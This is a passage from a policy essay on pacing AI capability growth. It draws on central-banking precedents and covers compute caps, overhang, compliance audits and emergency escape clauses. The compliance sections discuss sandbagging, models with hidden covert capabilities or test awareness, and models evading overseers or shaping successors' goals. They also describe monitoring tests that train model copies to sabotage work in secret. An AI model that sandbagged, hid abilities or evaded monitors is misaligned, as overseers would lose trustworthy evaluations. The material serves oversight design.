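The formula uses a coefficient of 2 on the assumption that taking one percentage point of compute away from research lowers growth by half a point. In the table, the first cut of 12 points lowered growth by only 2.4 points, or 0.2 for each percentage point cut. Gan's square-root formula implies about 0.13. An authority would have to act without knowing which of these figures was right.

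William Brainard studied this problem in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). If a policymaker is unsure how strongly a control works, using it more also makes the result more uncertain, so it is usually best to correct only part of the error. Let m be the expected effect of each percentage point and s the standard deviation of that effect. The cut that minimises the average squared miss is

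cut = excess × m/(m² + s²)

With an excess of 6, m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the best cut is 24 percentage points, which lowers the share from 64% to 40%. Without the uncertainty (s = 0), the best cut would be 30 points. Central bankers often cite this result as a reason to move in small steps.

It is a weaker reason for an AI authority, because Brainard's calculation treats growing too slowly as just as harmful as growing too fast. Suppose the authority instead wants to be about 84% sure of getting growth down to 10. It has to plan for an effect one standard deviation below its best guess, or 0.1, so it needs a cut of 60 points. That would leave capability research with 4% of compute, close to the 5% that the AI Futures Project's minimums would leave. (This stretches a simple approximation a long way, but it shows how much depends on which error one fears.)

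A large cut is also easier to reverse than a large gain in capability. If research slows more than the authority intended, the authority can return chips the next month. If the danger is close, starting with a strict allowance and relaxing it as evidence arrives therefore makes more sense than the usual caution about large steps would suggest. If the danger is still years away, Brainard's smaller steps disrupt research less and let the authority learn how strong its control is.

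### What builds up behind a limit

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains that the overhang behind a limit takes a different form under each control. Under a cap on compute, the overhang is chips that serve customers but could be returned to research. Under a wait, it is finished models that companies are not yet allowed to use for research. If the authority blocks training runs or limits pretraining loss, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the company can use them all in one large run when the restriction ends. Spies can also steal unused algorithms.

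These stores would take different amounts of time to release. A finished model can start helping with research immediately, but a 60-day wait never stores up more than about 60 days of progress. Unused algorithms need a new training run before they can help, but they can accumulate without any such limit. Reassigned chips can speed up future experiments, but they can't make up two years of missed experiments in a week. A compute cap therefore seems less likely than a block on training to end in a sudden jump. Larsen and colleagues would like the loss limit better if it also restricted the search for better pretraining algorithms.

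AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions for rapid catch-up. The policy has to end suddenly, or someone has to evade it, and progress has to be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the policy. Suppose a dangerous capability is 30 points away and would arrive in two years at the unrestricted growth rate of 15 points a year. A limit of 7.5 points applies for the first year and then ends.

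| Part of the lost growth that companies recover at once | Sudden jump when the limit ends | Delay to the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 6 months |
| Half | 3.75 points | 3 months |
| All | 7.5 points | None |

In the last case the limit only shifts time between stages, so the world spends longer with weaker models and less time with those just below the danger level. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* objects to early pauses for this reason, saying they may add no time in the period that matters most. It recommends caps on research compute that an authority can adjust as capabilities grow.

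Time with weaker models can still be valuable if people use it for work they could not do faster later. Negotiating a treaty and securing data centres both take months, however capable the models are. Larsen and Dean want to use the year their cap might gain to put a more durable policy in place. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a temporary delay does net harm only if faster progress afterwards does more harm than the earlier time did good. A government with no plan for the extra year has a much weaker case for delay, particularly if its limit is likely to collapse suddenly.

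A gradual exit removes the first of AI Impacts' conditions. The authority could let the research share rise by no more than a tenth of its current level each month, so going from 15% back to 64% would take about 15 months. The same schedule should apply after an emergency suspension, unless the emergency requires faster research.

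## Checking compliance and preventing manipulation of the measure

A company that wants to grow faster than the limit allows may be better off hiding the growth than breaking the rule openly. Central banks had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they began to control quantities they had previously only observed.

### Goodhart's law and the British corset

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. British data from the 1960s had seemed to show a stable link between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, but it broke down after the authorities removed their ceilings on bank lending in 1971. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

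Between 1973 and 1980, Britain limited the growth of bank deposits on and off with a rule known as the "corset". A bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate had to place up to half of the excess with the Bank of England, which paid no interest on it. Banks responded by arranging credit in ways that the measure missed. Instead of making a loan, a bank would guarantee a company's IOU for a fee, and an investor outside the banking system would buy it, so the company got its money without adding to the bank's deposits. When the corset ended in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books, and the main measure of the money supply jumped by about 5% in a month.

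A measure can look perfect in past data and still fail this way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's capability would grow by 16 points without a limit, the limit is 10, and each point of growth it gives up costs it $1 billion. It can also hide m points of growth for $m²/4 billion. Each further point costs more to hide because the first tricks are cheap and later ones are harder and riskier. The marginal cost of hiding is $m/2 billion per point, which reaches the $1 billion cost of restraint at m = 2. The company therefore hides 2 points and gives up the other 4, so measured growth is 10 and true growth is 12. Past data would show no sign of the problem because the company had no reason to hide anything before the limit existed. If auditors make hiding four times as expensive, the company hides only half a point.

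Under a growth limit, those 2 hidden points help only once, because the next year's starting score is also 2 points too low. To exceed the limit again, the company would have to hide 4 points in total. Companies also gain if their models do unusually well in the test that sets the starting score, so evaluators should put the same effort and tools into the January test as into the December one.

### Five ways to comply only on paper

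| What a company might do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Train a model so that the loss test understates its ability | Auditors read the training methods and data, and give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities |
| Move effort to training stages that the measure ignores | Evaluators test the finished model, and auditors count the compute used at every stage |
| Make a model underperform on tests | Evaluators train a copy on the tested tasks, and auditors search research records for deliberate weakening |
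| Split a large advance into small releases | The authority compares every model with a fixed starting score |
| Keep the best model internal | Evaluators test internal models, and auditors match training runs to the models a company declares |

Larsen and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to show the weakness of the loss test. A model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Any competent auditor would notice that, but Larsen and colleagues see a harder problem in changes that a company might make for good technical reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. If such a change also makes the reported loss worse, someone has to decide whether it counts as manipulation, and they note that Pachocki's proposal for common limits doesn't specify who would decide.

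Even an honestly run loss test can't detect progress in reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They see this as a reason to add other limits, though they would still welcome one on loss.

Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect it by training the model on AI research tasks and having automated auditors check the company's research for signs that it taught the model to fail. The training helps because a model that is hiding a skill should recover it much faster than a model without the skill could learn it. But a model might also underperform without any instruction from the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities,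 and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Splitting an advance into small releases is most effective for evading rules that apply to one model at a time. Suppose a waiting period applies only when a new model is at least 5 points better than the last. Four releases of 4 points each in one year would raise capability by 16 points without triggering the waiting period, but all 16 points would count toward an annual limit.

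Companies can share their internal models with an outside evaluator, as they did in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But an evaluator that relies on a company to identify its best model could miss one the company doesn't declare. A record of all large training runs would reduce this risk, because the company would have to explain any run that didn't produce a declared model.

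### Accounting for every chip-hour

Larsen and Dean propose such a record, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. Companies would need it under a cap on research compute, but it would also help to enforce most other limits, since a company could otherwise ignore them on chips that it didn't report. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Logging.** The company enters every job on its chips in a database, along with details such as the user, chip type, hours, model and data, and whether the output feeds into training.
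2. **Classification.** AI tools and human reviewers decide which jobs count as capability research. A job counts if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety.
3. **Conversion.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. It also estimates idle capacity, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.
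4. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the share of compute that goes to each use.
5. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the published figures.

Converting chip hours into computing power can greatly change the measured split between safety and capability research. Suppose safety researchers use a million hours on old chips that each do half as much work as an H100, while capability researchers use a million hours on new chips that each do 2.5 times as much work as an H100. Capability research then accounts for 50% of the chip hours but 83% of the computing power.

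The disclosure also has to separate compute that only serves customers from compute whose output the company later trains on. In Larsen and Dean's example, 19% of compute serves customers, and the company later trains on the output of 2%. Without a separate entry for that 2%, a company could produce training data and report the work as serving customers.

Auditors could check the labels by sampling. If 5% of chip-hours carry a false label, a random sample of 60 jobs, weighted by chip-hours, has about a 95% chance of including at least one falsely labelled job. If 1% do, the auditor would need about 300 jobs for the same chance. This assumes that the auditor recognises any false label in the sample.

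Sampling can't find jobs that the company never logged. To find those, auditors would have to compare the log with the chips the company owns or rents and the electricity those chips use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips. These can measure activity but can't identify the computation. The board also warns that developers can rent data centres in other jurisdictions. Still, it considers the amount and allocation of compute verifiable now or in the near future, unlike many properties of the models themselves.

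### Is it safety research or capability research?

Classifying research is the hardest step. A better method of spotting a model's mistakes, for example, could help overseers catch deception, but it could also serve as a grader in reinforcement learning and make the next model more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to have such mixed uses, and companies to understand it much better than any regulator. Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing on the permitted side can greatly advance capability, but an auditor would still have to judge whether that condition is met.

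The AI Futures Project's rule would require companies to publish their safety work, and so share any capability gains with competitors. Auditors could then avoid most of these judgments, because they would mainly have to check that the work was public, which is much easier than judging its purpose. Companies could keep some code secret with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability gains were still published.

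Publication has a drawback under a growth limit, because any capability gains spread to everyone, including developers in countries with no limit. The group also describes an alternative in which the work stays private and auditors estimate how much the company would gain by using it in its frontier models. This prevents the spread but brings back the difficult judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

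### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could make some of these judgments, since they can talk to researchers and follow a project from the start. Amodei also wants them to report incidents and examine how a company trains its models, and he cites bank supervision as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners at the largest US banks, and they are legally entitled to see the banks' records.

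Bank supervision is only a partly encouraging precedent. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had some 65 examiners assigned to the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warnings in reports they did receive.

Anthropic's arrangement is much smaller. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The METR team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, that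 Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. For its assessment of research acceleration, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR refuses funding from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Gyges is more concerned about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from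 a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

The lack of authority seems the most serious of these objections, because METR's own account of its spring pilot supports it. Companies could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve good relations with the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure standards. A legal right of access would solve much of this, since the evaluator wouldn't depend on being invited back.

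### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of mid-July. Two of its main claims were that strong covert capabilities were unlikely and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company was very unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

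This reassurance will therefore weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic's safety work gets no worse. A growth limit would slow this weakening.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the terms of the review, which predated the embedded team, allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. But the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

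According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in the public version of the same report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These differences could arise without bad faith, but under a growth limit many results would be this close to the threshold.

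Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, doubts that verification should come first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists elsewhere can judge the evaluators too. A growth limit avoids part of the problem with vague claims, because a claim such as "our best model gained 9.6 points on this index" is precise enough to verify or disprove.

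### Secret tests, whistleblowers and fines

The AI Futures Project would include private benchmarks in the capability index. Benchmark designers usually keep questions secret so that companies can't train on them to raise their scores. Under a growth limit, companies would want lower scores, and secrecy would make it harder to train a model to fail particular questions. A model that did much worse on public questions than on equally hard secret ones would deserve investigation. This comparison might not catch a company that weakened a whole skill during tests, because the model's scores would fall on both sets of questions.

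Companies may not want to give an evaluator a secret model, and evaluators don't want to give companies their secret test questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a partial solution called confidential computing, a hardware feature of recent chips. Both sides inspect the test program, each supplies its secret part, and both see only the final results. The board doubts that this would withstand every attack by a state.

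Whistleblowers can report what a company left out of its records. The AI Futures Project thinks that protecting and interviewing them might be enough to verify compute use, provided penalties are harsh. If 50 employees know about a false log, and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one reports it is 78%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, that chance falls to 14%. Automating research would therefore weaken this check when an authority most needed it, so it is important to preserve the agents' own records.

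The size of a fine should depend on the chance of detection. If a company expects to gain $2 billion by hiding growth and sees a 25% chance that auditors will catch it, only a fine above $8 billion makes cheating unprofitable. With an 80% chance, the fine only has to exceed $2.5 billion. Governments may hesitate to impose the larger fine, so better detection also makes the threat more believable.

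Lying to auditors should carry its own penalty. A deleted log or an undeclared model is much easier to prove than excess growth in noisy capability scores, so a heavy fine for either would work even if nobody could tell how fast capability had grown.

### What auditors still couldn't verify

No test can establish the most that a model can do. If evaluators try hard to find a hidden ability and fail, the ability may be absent or they may have missed it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current methods of examining a model's inner workings inadequate to settle such questions for outsiders. Auditors also can't log ideas, so a researcher who discovers a better training method during permitted work can keep it for later without using any chip-hours. Checks between rival governments are even harder because auditors may have no access.

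An authority can reduce these gaps by comparing records that a company would struggle to falsify together. If a company doubled its research compute in a year while its measured growth fell by half, the authority would have good reason to test the company's models again, although the research might just have gone badly.

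## Writing exceptions that do not destroy the rule

Few people would believe a government that promised to keep a growth limit in all circumstances. Anyone can imagine a war or a crippling cyberattack in which it would let AI companies speed up, so companies would prepare for that day regardless of the law. If the law had no procedure for suspending the limit, nobody could tell how large a suspension would be or when it would end, and people might think the first one had ended the limit for good.

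An escape clause names in advance the emergencies that allow a government to exceed the limit. A government that exceeds it without such an emergency has then plainly broken its word. But a government already tempted to break its promise might use the clause as an excuse, so invoking it has to be possible but unpleasant.

### What an override should cost

In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1988) proposed that a central bank follow a simple rule that outsiders can check, and override it after a large shock only by accepting a penalty. The penalty might be smaller bonuses or lengthy testimony before Congress. They argued that policymakers can write their response to familiar events into a rule, but not their response to wars, financial panics or "horizon-expanding inventions", which happen too rarely for anyone to learn the right reaction.

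A short calculation shows how the cost works. Suppose an emergency makes a country want s more points of AI growth than the limit allows. Refusing them costs the government s²/2, and invoking the clause costs it c in hearings, lost votes and damaged trust. The government invokes the clause when s²/2 is greater than c, which means when

s > √(2c)

The threshold is 4 points when c = 8 and 6 points when c = 18. If the yearly shock is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the government would invoke the clause about once in 11 years when c = 8 and once in 44 years when c = 18.

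This assumes that the government is content with the limit in an ordinary year. If it always wants 2 points more than the limit allows, then at c = 8 it will invoke the clause after a shock of only 2 points, which happens about one year in four. Restoring the threshold of 4 would require raising c to 18.

A standing temptation can also make the whole compromise a mistake. The next table applies Flood and Isard's formulas to a growth limit, giving equal weight to harm from an unanswered shock and harm from growing too fast. Shocks are equally likely anywhere between −8 and 8 points.

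| Arrangement | Average loss if the standing temptation is 3 points | Average loss if it is 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| The authority never overrides the rule | 30.3 | 85.3 |
| It overrides the rule for the larger half of shocks | 24.0 | 97.3 |
| It decides afresh every year | 28.7 | 138.7 |

The rule with an override is the best of the three under the smaller temptation, but the plain rule is best under the larger one, because people then expect so much excess growth whenever the authority is free to choose. An escape clause is therefore worth having only if the emergencies it covers are large compared with the everyday pressure to go faster. Flood and Isard add that their analysis does not support announcing a rule and then not taking it seriously.

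An override can also influence policy without anyone using it. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003) restates a 1992 result about a government that can dismiss its central banker at a political cost. The banker ignores ordinary pressure but gives way in extreme cases, just far enough that the government would no longer gain from a dismissal. Suppose the override cost c is 8 and an emergency creates a demand for 10 extra points. An AI authority could allow 6, which would leave 4 unmet at a cost of 4²/2 = 8, so the government would gain nothing by overriding the authority to get all 10. An authority bound by a fixed legal maximum couldn't make this concession, so the law would need a second, higher maximum for emergencies.

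In practice, the people who punish an override are those who notice it and can do something about it, whom Lohmann calls the audience. Voters can remove a government, but few can tell a justified exception from an unjustified one, and the specialists who can tell have little power. Germany's Bundesbank regularly missed its target for the money supply, explained why to the specialists who followed it, and kept its reputation. An AI authority could hope for the same treatment from evaluators and researchers if it published its reasons. But much of the evidence about foreign AI systems or cyberattacks would be secret, and an audience that can't see it has to either trust every suspension or condemn them all.

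### When expecting a suspension brings it about

Even a well-chosen penalty for using an exception may not protect the rule. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) studies a country that fixes its exchange rate but can devalue if its government accepts a political penalty. Workers who expect a devaluation ask for higher wages to protect themselves against rising prices. At the old exchange rate, those wages make the country's goods too expensive and put people out of work. This gives the government a stronger reason to devalue, and it does so, as the workers expected.

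In one of Obstfeld's examples, the same political cost can lead to either of two outcomes. If people expect the government to devalue only after severe shocks, the chance of devaluation in each period is 13.5%, and the country does better than with a permanently fixed rate that has no escape clause (a loss of 1.90 on Obstfeld's scale, against 2.16). If they expect it to devalue more readily, the chance is 44.6% and the loss is 2.65, which is worse than with the fixed rate. Another example has three possible outcomes, the worst almost as bad as having no rule. There was only one outcome when the standing temptation was small and the government was fairly unwilling to accommodate people's expectations.

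Sterling's exit from the European exchange-rate mechanism in 1992 had some of these features. The mechanism fixed European exchange rates but let governments change them by agreement. According to Naef, in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, the British government wanted to belong, but not enough to make the country suffer higher mortgage rates and unemployment. Speculators noticed and bet against the pound. On 16 September the government raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and then announced 15%. The Bank of England sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September, according to The Herald, but Britain still left the mechanism. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) put the loss at £3.3 billion.

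Market expectations were only one cause of the 1992 sterling crisis. A Treasury minister told Parliament that the main cause was Germany's high interest rates after reunification, and that speculation then triggered the crisis (Hansard, 1992). Defending the pound was still expensive, and Treasury papers reported by The Independent suggest that ministers would have done better to withdraw from the Exchange Rate Mechanism as soon as the crisis began than to drain the reserves. A limit on AI capability growth needs a way to decide quickly whether an emergency qualifies for an exception, since weeks of visible hesitation would give companies time to prepare for a suspension and lobby for it.

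AI companies could bring about a suspension of the limit by stockpiling. The AI Futures Project warns that even during a complete pause, companies might generate training data for later use. They could also save up untested methods. The larger these stockpiles, the more growth a suspension would release, and the more the government would give up by refusing one.

Suppose the cost of invoking the clause is 18, so the government suspends the limit when the pressure exceeds 6 points. Stockpiles add 4 points to the pressure. All the figures are invented.

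| | Pressure without stockpiles | Pressure with stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year (80% of years) | 0 | 4 |
| Minor emergency (15%) | 3 | 7 |
| Major emergency (5%) | 7 | 11 |
| Chance of a suspension in a given year | 5% | 20% |

If a stockpile costs $10 billion and would be worth $100 billion in a suspension, building it is profitable only when the chance of a suspension is above 10%. Companies' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, even when the law and the emergencies are the same. If companies expect a 5% chance, they don't build stockpiles and the chance stays at 5%, but if they expect 20%, they build them and the chance becomes 20%.

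Raising the cost of the clause to 32 would lift the threshold to 8 points. A suspension would then happen at most 5% of the time, too rarely for stockpiling to pay. But without stockpiles, the government would also refuse to suspend the limit in a major emergency, which is what the clause was for. A better remedy is to allow only a few extra points of growth. If that cut the value of a stockpile to $40 billion, stockpiling would pay only if the chance of the clause being used exceeded 25%, which it never does. A clause for a growth limit should therefore grant a fixed amount of extra growth and never switch the limit off.

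### How earlier suspensions ended

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the promise had an unwritten exception. In a major war, the government could stop paying out gold and print money, on the understanding that it would return to the old price afterwards. Ideally it would return after the same delay in every war, so that lenders knew what to expect.

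Britain stopped paying out gold in February 1797, after a run on the banks and under threat of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last months, but it lasted until 1821. After the war ended in 1815, the Bank of England asked for a postponement each time the date for the return to gold approached, in 1816 and again in 1818. Bordo and Kydland count these delays as breaches of the rule, even though Britain eventually returned at the old price. They suggest that this record may have helped Britain borrow on a larger scale during the First World War.

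The United States took even longer. It issued paper money during the Civil War without specifying when people could exchange it for gold. Congress began withdrawing the paper in 1866 and stopped in 1868, when falling prices caused a public outcry. The law that set a date passed by one vote in 1875, and the country returned to gold in 1879, nearly 14 years after the war. France suspended gold payments in 1914 and resumed them in 1928 with the franc worth far less. Italy's currency was off gold for more than half the period that Bordo and Kydland studied.

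Countries with a strong reputation could therefore suspend the rule and return to it, but none of these governments found it easy to end a suspension without a date fixed beforehand. Returning was also painful because restoring the old gold price required general prices to fall. The equivalent under a growth limit is deducting the extra growth from later allowances. A government that had to deduct 15 points would probably give up, which is another reason to keep the exception small.

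When New Zealand made its central bank independent in 1989, it let ministers order the bank to pursue a different objective for up to 12 months, provided that they published the order and put it before parliament. No government used this override while that law was in force. The publicity probably helped, because ministers could no longer pressure the bank in private and deny it. But the lack of use doesn't prove that the override was suitably difficult to use, since New Zealand may have had no emergency that called for it.

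The European Union has tried both a loose and a tight exception to its limits on government borrowing. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, it activated a general escape clause with no numerical ceiling or end date. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU extended the clause, which stayed in force until the end of 2023. In 2025 it used a different clause to let individual countries spend up to an extra 1.5% of national income a year on defence for four years. By July 2025 it had approved this exception for 15 countries. It is too early to know whether they will return to the ordinary limits on time.

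Germany tightened its clause in a similar way. Halac and Yared (2016) note in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* that until 2010 the government could exceed its borrowing limit after any "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that might fit almost any recession. The newer wording covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament must approve each use and a plan for repaying the excess.

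### Four clauses for a growth limit

Bordo and Kydland favour including only the most important exceptions, because a long list confuses the public about whether the government means to keep the rule. A longer list also makes it more likely that some exception will be used. If each exception has a 5% chance of being used in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is used is about 10% with two exceptions and about 40% with ten.

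The next table contains four draft clauses for a limit of 10 index points a year. Two cover emergencies that call for faster growth, one rewards progress on safety, and one slows growth after an incident. The numbers are placeholders.

| | Rival state's advance | Urgent defensive need | Safety milestone | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two independent findings that the rival will take the lead within a year | A specific threat, and tests in which permitted models fail to counter it | A monitoring test that the authority fixed before the year began | Records of a model evading its overseers or breaking into outside systems |
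| Who declares it | The head of government, subject to a vote of the legislature within 30 days | The authority and the agency in charge of the defence, jointly | The authority, after outside evaluators run the test | The authority alone, on the same day |
| Change | Up to 3 extra points | One model may exceed the ceiling by up to 3 points | 12 points a year instead of 10 | No capability research with the affected models |
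| Duration | 90 days, renewable once | 60 days, renewable once | Until the year ends or a newer model fails the test | 30 days, or longer with published reasons |
| What stays limited | Growth beyond 3 extra points, with all testing, security and waiting rules in force | General release, and any use of the model in AI research | Growth above 12 points | All other research, at the ordinary rate |
| Path back | The extra points come off the next two years' allowances | The company withdraws the model | The allowance returns to 10 | The company finds the cause, repairs it and passes a repeat test |

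If a country used all 3 extra points under the rival-state clause, its allowance would be 8.5 points in each of the next two years. That limit is strict enough to matter but mild enough that a later government might keep to it. Only one emergency increase should be in effect at a time, because otherwise a government could combine several to suspend the rule altogether.

The defensive clause is narrow because a model that can repair a new class of software flaw can usually exploit it too. Before declaring an emergency, the authority should check whether defenders could manage with more computing power for their existing models. If they could, the emergency justifies only reallocating chips to them. The clause has a lasting drawback even when everyone obeys it, because a company that withdraws its model after the emergency still knows how it built it. Evaluators should include the withdrawn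 model when they set the next year's ceiling, so that the company can't reintroduce it as new progress.

Unlike an emergency, a safety milestone is something the authority should want companies to reach. The test should be hard, but a company that passes it should receive the reward without penalty. The AI Futures Project favours letting companies advance when they have a strong case that doing so is safe, because capable AI can then help with safety research for longer. As with Pachocki's milestones, the wording has to be precise.

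Outside evaluators could test a company's monitoring by training copies of a model to sabotage their work in secret, then seeing whether the monitoring catches them. To show with 95% confidence that the monitoring catches at least 95% of such copies, the company would have to catch all of 59 copies, or all but one of 93. The evaluators would have to invent new kinds of sabotage each time, or the company would learn to detect only the old ones. Since a stronger model might evade monitoring that worked on a weaker one, the company should repeat the test with every new model.

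Slowing down after an incident needs much less proof than speeding up in an emergency, because a company loses only about 0.8 points of growth if the authority mistakenly orders a 30-day stop. The AI Futures Project points out that slowing down is a clumsy response when a company catches a model trying to shape its successor's goals. Taking that model out of use until the company has a good remedy matters more, so the clause applies to the affected models first.

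This clause gives companies a reason to hide incidents. If a company thinks auditors have a one-in-four chance of discovering a hidden incident, the penalty for hiding it must exceed 3.3 points of growth, which is four times the growth it would lose by reporting. The stop should also end automatically after 30 days unless the authority publishes reasons for extending it, so that the authority can't prolong the freeze indefinitely by staying silent.

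### Testing the rival-state clause

The rival-state clause is the easiest to abuse, because those who would supply the evidence would also gain from suspending the limit. AI companies know foreign models well because they test and compete with them every day, but they would profit from faster growth. Military and intelligence agencies have better access to secret programmes but may want more capable AI for themselves.

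The United States went through something similar in the late 1950s, when politicians and the press warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, estimated a larger Soviet force than other agencies did. Satellite photographs then showed that the gap didn't exist. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers, far fewer than the hundreds forecast earlier.

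Suppose a rival is about to take the lead in 5% of years, and companies raise the alarm in all of those years and in 40% of the others. Only 12% of alarms are then correct, because there are far more years in which an alarm can be false. Suppose independent assessors then examine each alarm and confirm 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

| Evidence | Chance that the rival is really about to take the lead |
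|---|---|
| The companies' alarm alone | 12% |
| The alarm and one independent confirmation | 54% |
| The alarm and two independent confirmations | 91% |

After a single confirmation, the claim is only slightly more likely to be true than false. Two confirmations are much more convincing, but only if they are independent. If an intelligence agency and a panel of scientists both rely on the same company's analysis of a foreign model, the second confirmation adds almost nothing. One finding should therefore come from government evaluators who test the rival's models themselves, and the other from sources that no AI company controls. Company evidence could start an inquiry but should not count toward either finding. Requiring two confirmations would miss about one real advance in five, so the assessors should be able to reopen a case when new evidence arrives.

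Halac and Yared offer some theoretical support for this design. They study a principal, such as a legislature, that sets limits for an agent who knows more but always wants to spend more. If checking the agent's information is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a cap with an escape clause. The agent may spend freely up to the cap but must submit to an audit to ask for more. If the audit supports the request, the agent gets only the amount the evidence justifies.

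However, their main model assumes that an audit reveals the truth and that the principal is unbiased. An audit of a secret foreign programme would be much less reliable, and a government worried about losing a race might want the same answer as the companies. Without a trustworthy audit, the plain cap that Athey and colleagues recommended is the safer choice.

Even a correct warning that a rival is catching up wouldn't show that speeding up helps. Suppose a country leads by 5 points and grows by 10 a year while its rival grows by 16. The rival will draw level in 10 months. If suspending the limit gives the country 3 extra points, it stays ahead for 16 months. But the rival might copy some of the new progress. If it gained half of the extra points that way, the lead would last only 13 months, and if it gained all of them, the suspension would add danger without extending the lead. Before declaring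 an emergency, the government should have to show that companies can protect the new models from theft and copying. If they can't, improving security is more urgent than suspending the limit.

The clause could even reward carelessness. A foreign state might steal a model from a company with weak security, and the state's resulting advance would justify faster growth for that company. The company should get no extra points until it has repaired its defences. Rival governments face a similar danger. If two rival countries both have this clause, a suspension in one becomes evidence for a suspension in the other, and each government can truthfully say that it is only responding.

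Exceptions are harder to police when the evidence for them is secret. The law could let a committee of legislators with security clearance see the full evidence before the vote, and require the government to publish it after two years unless a court agreed to a delay. Publication would come too late to prevent extra growth that was allowed on wrong evidence, but officials and companies would have more reason to be careful about what they say in private if they expected their claims to be checked in public later.

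## Applying one limit to several companies and countries

A central bank is the only issuer of its currency, so nobody else can print more when it tightens policy. The comparison with central banking is weakest here because several companies in at least two countries can advance the AI frontier. If an authority slows one of them, another may take the lead. A law that caps growth at 10 points a year therefore has to specify whose growth it limits.

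### One ceiling, equal allowances or trade

Suppose the leading company's best model scores 170, the follower's best model scores 155, and the limit is 10 points a year. A common ceiling lets every company reach 180, so the follower may gain 25 points. Equal allowances let each company gain 10. Under tradable allowances, a company may sell points it doesn't need, as power stations sell permits to pollute.

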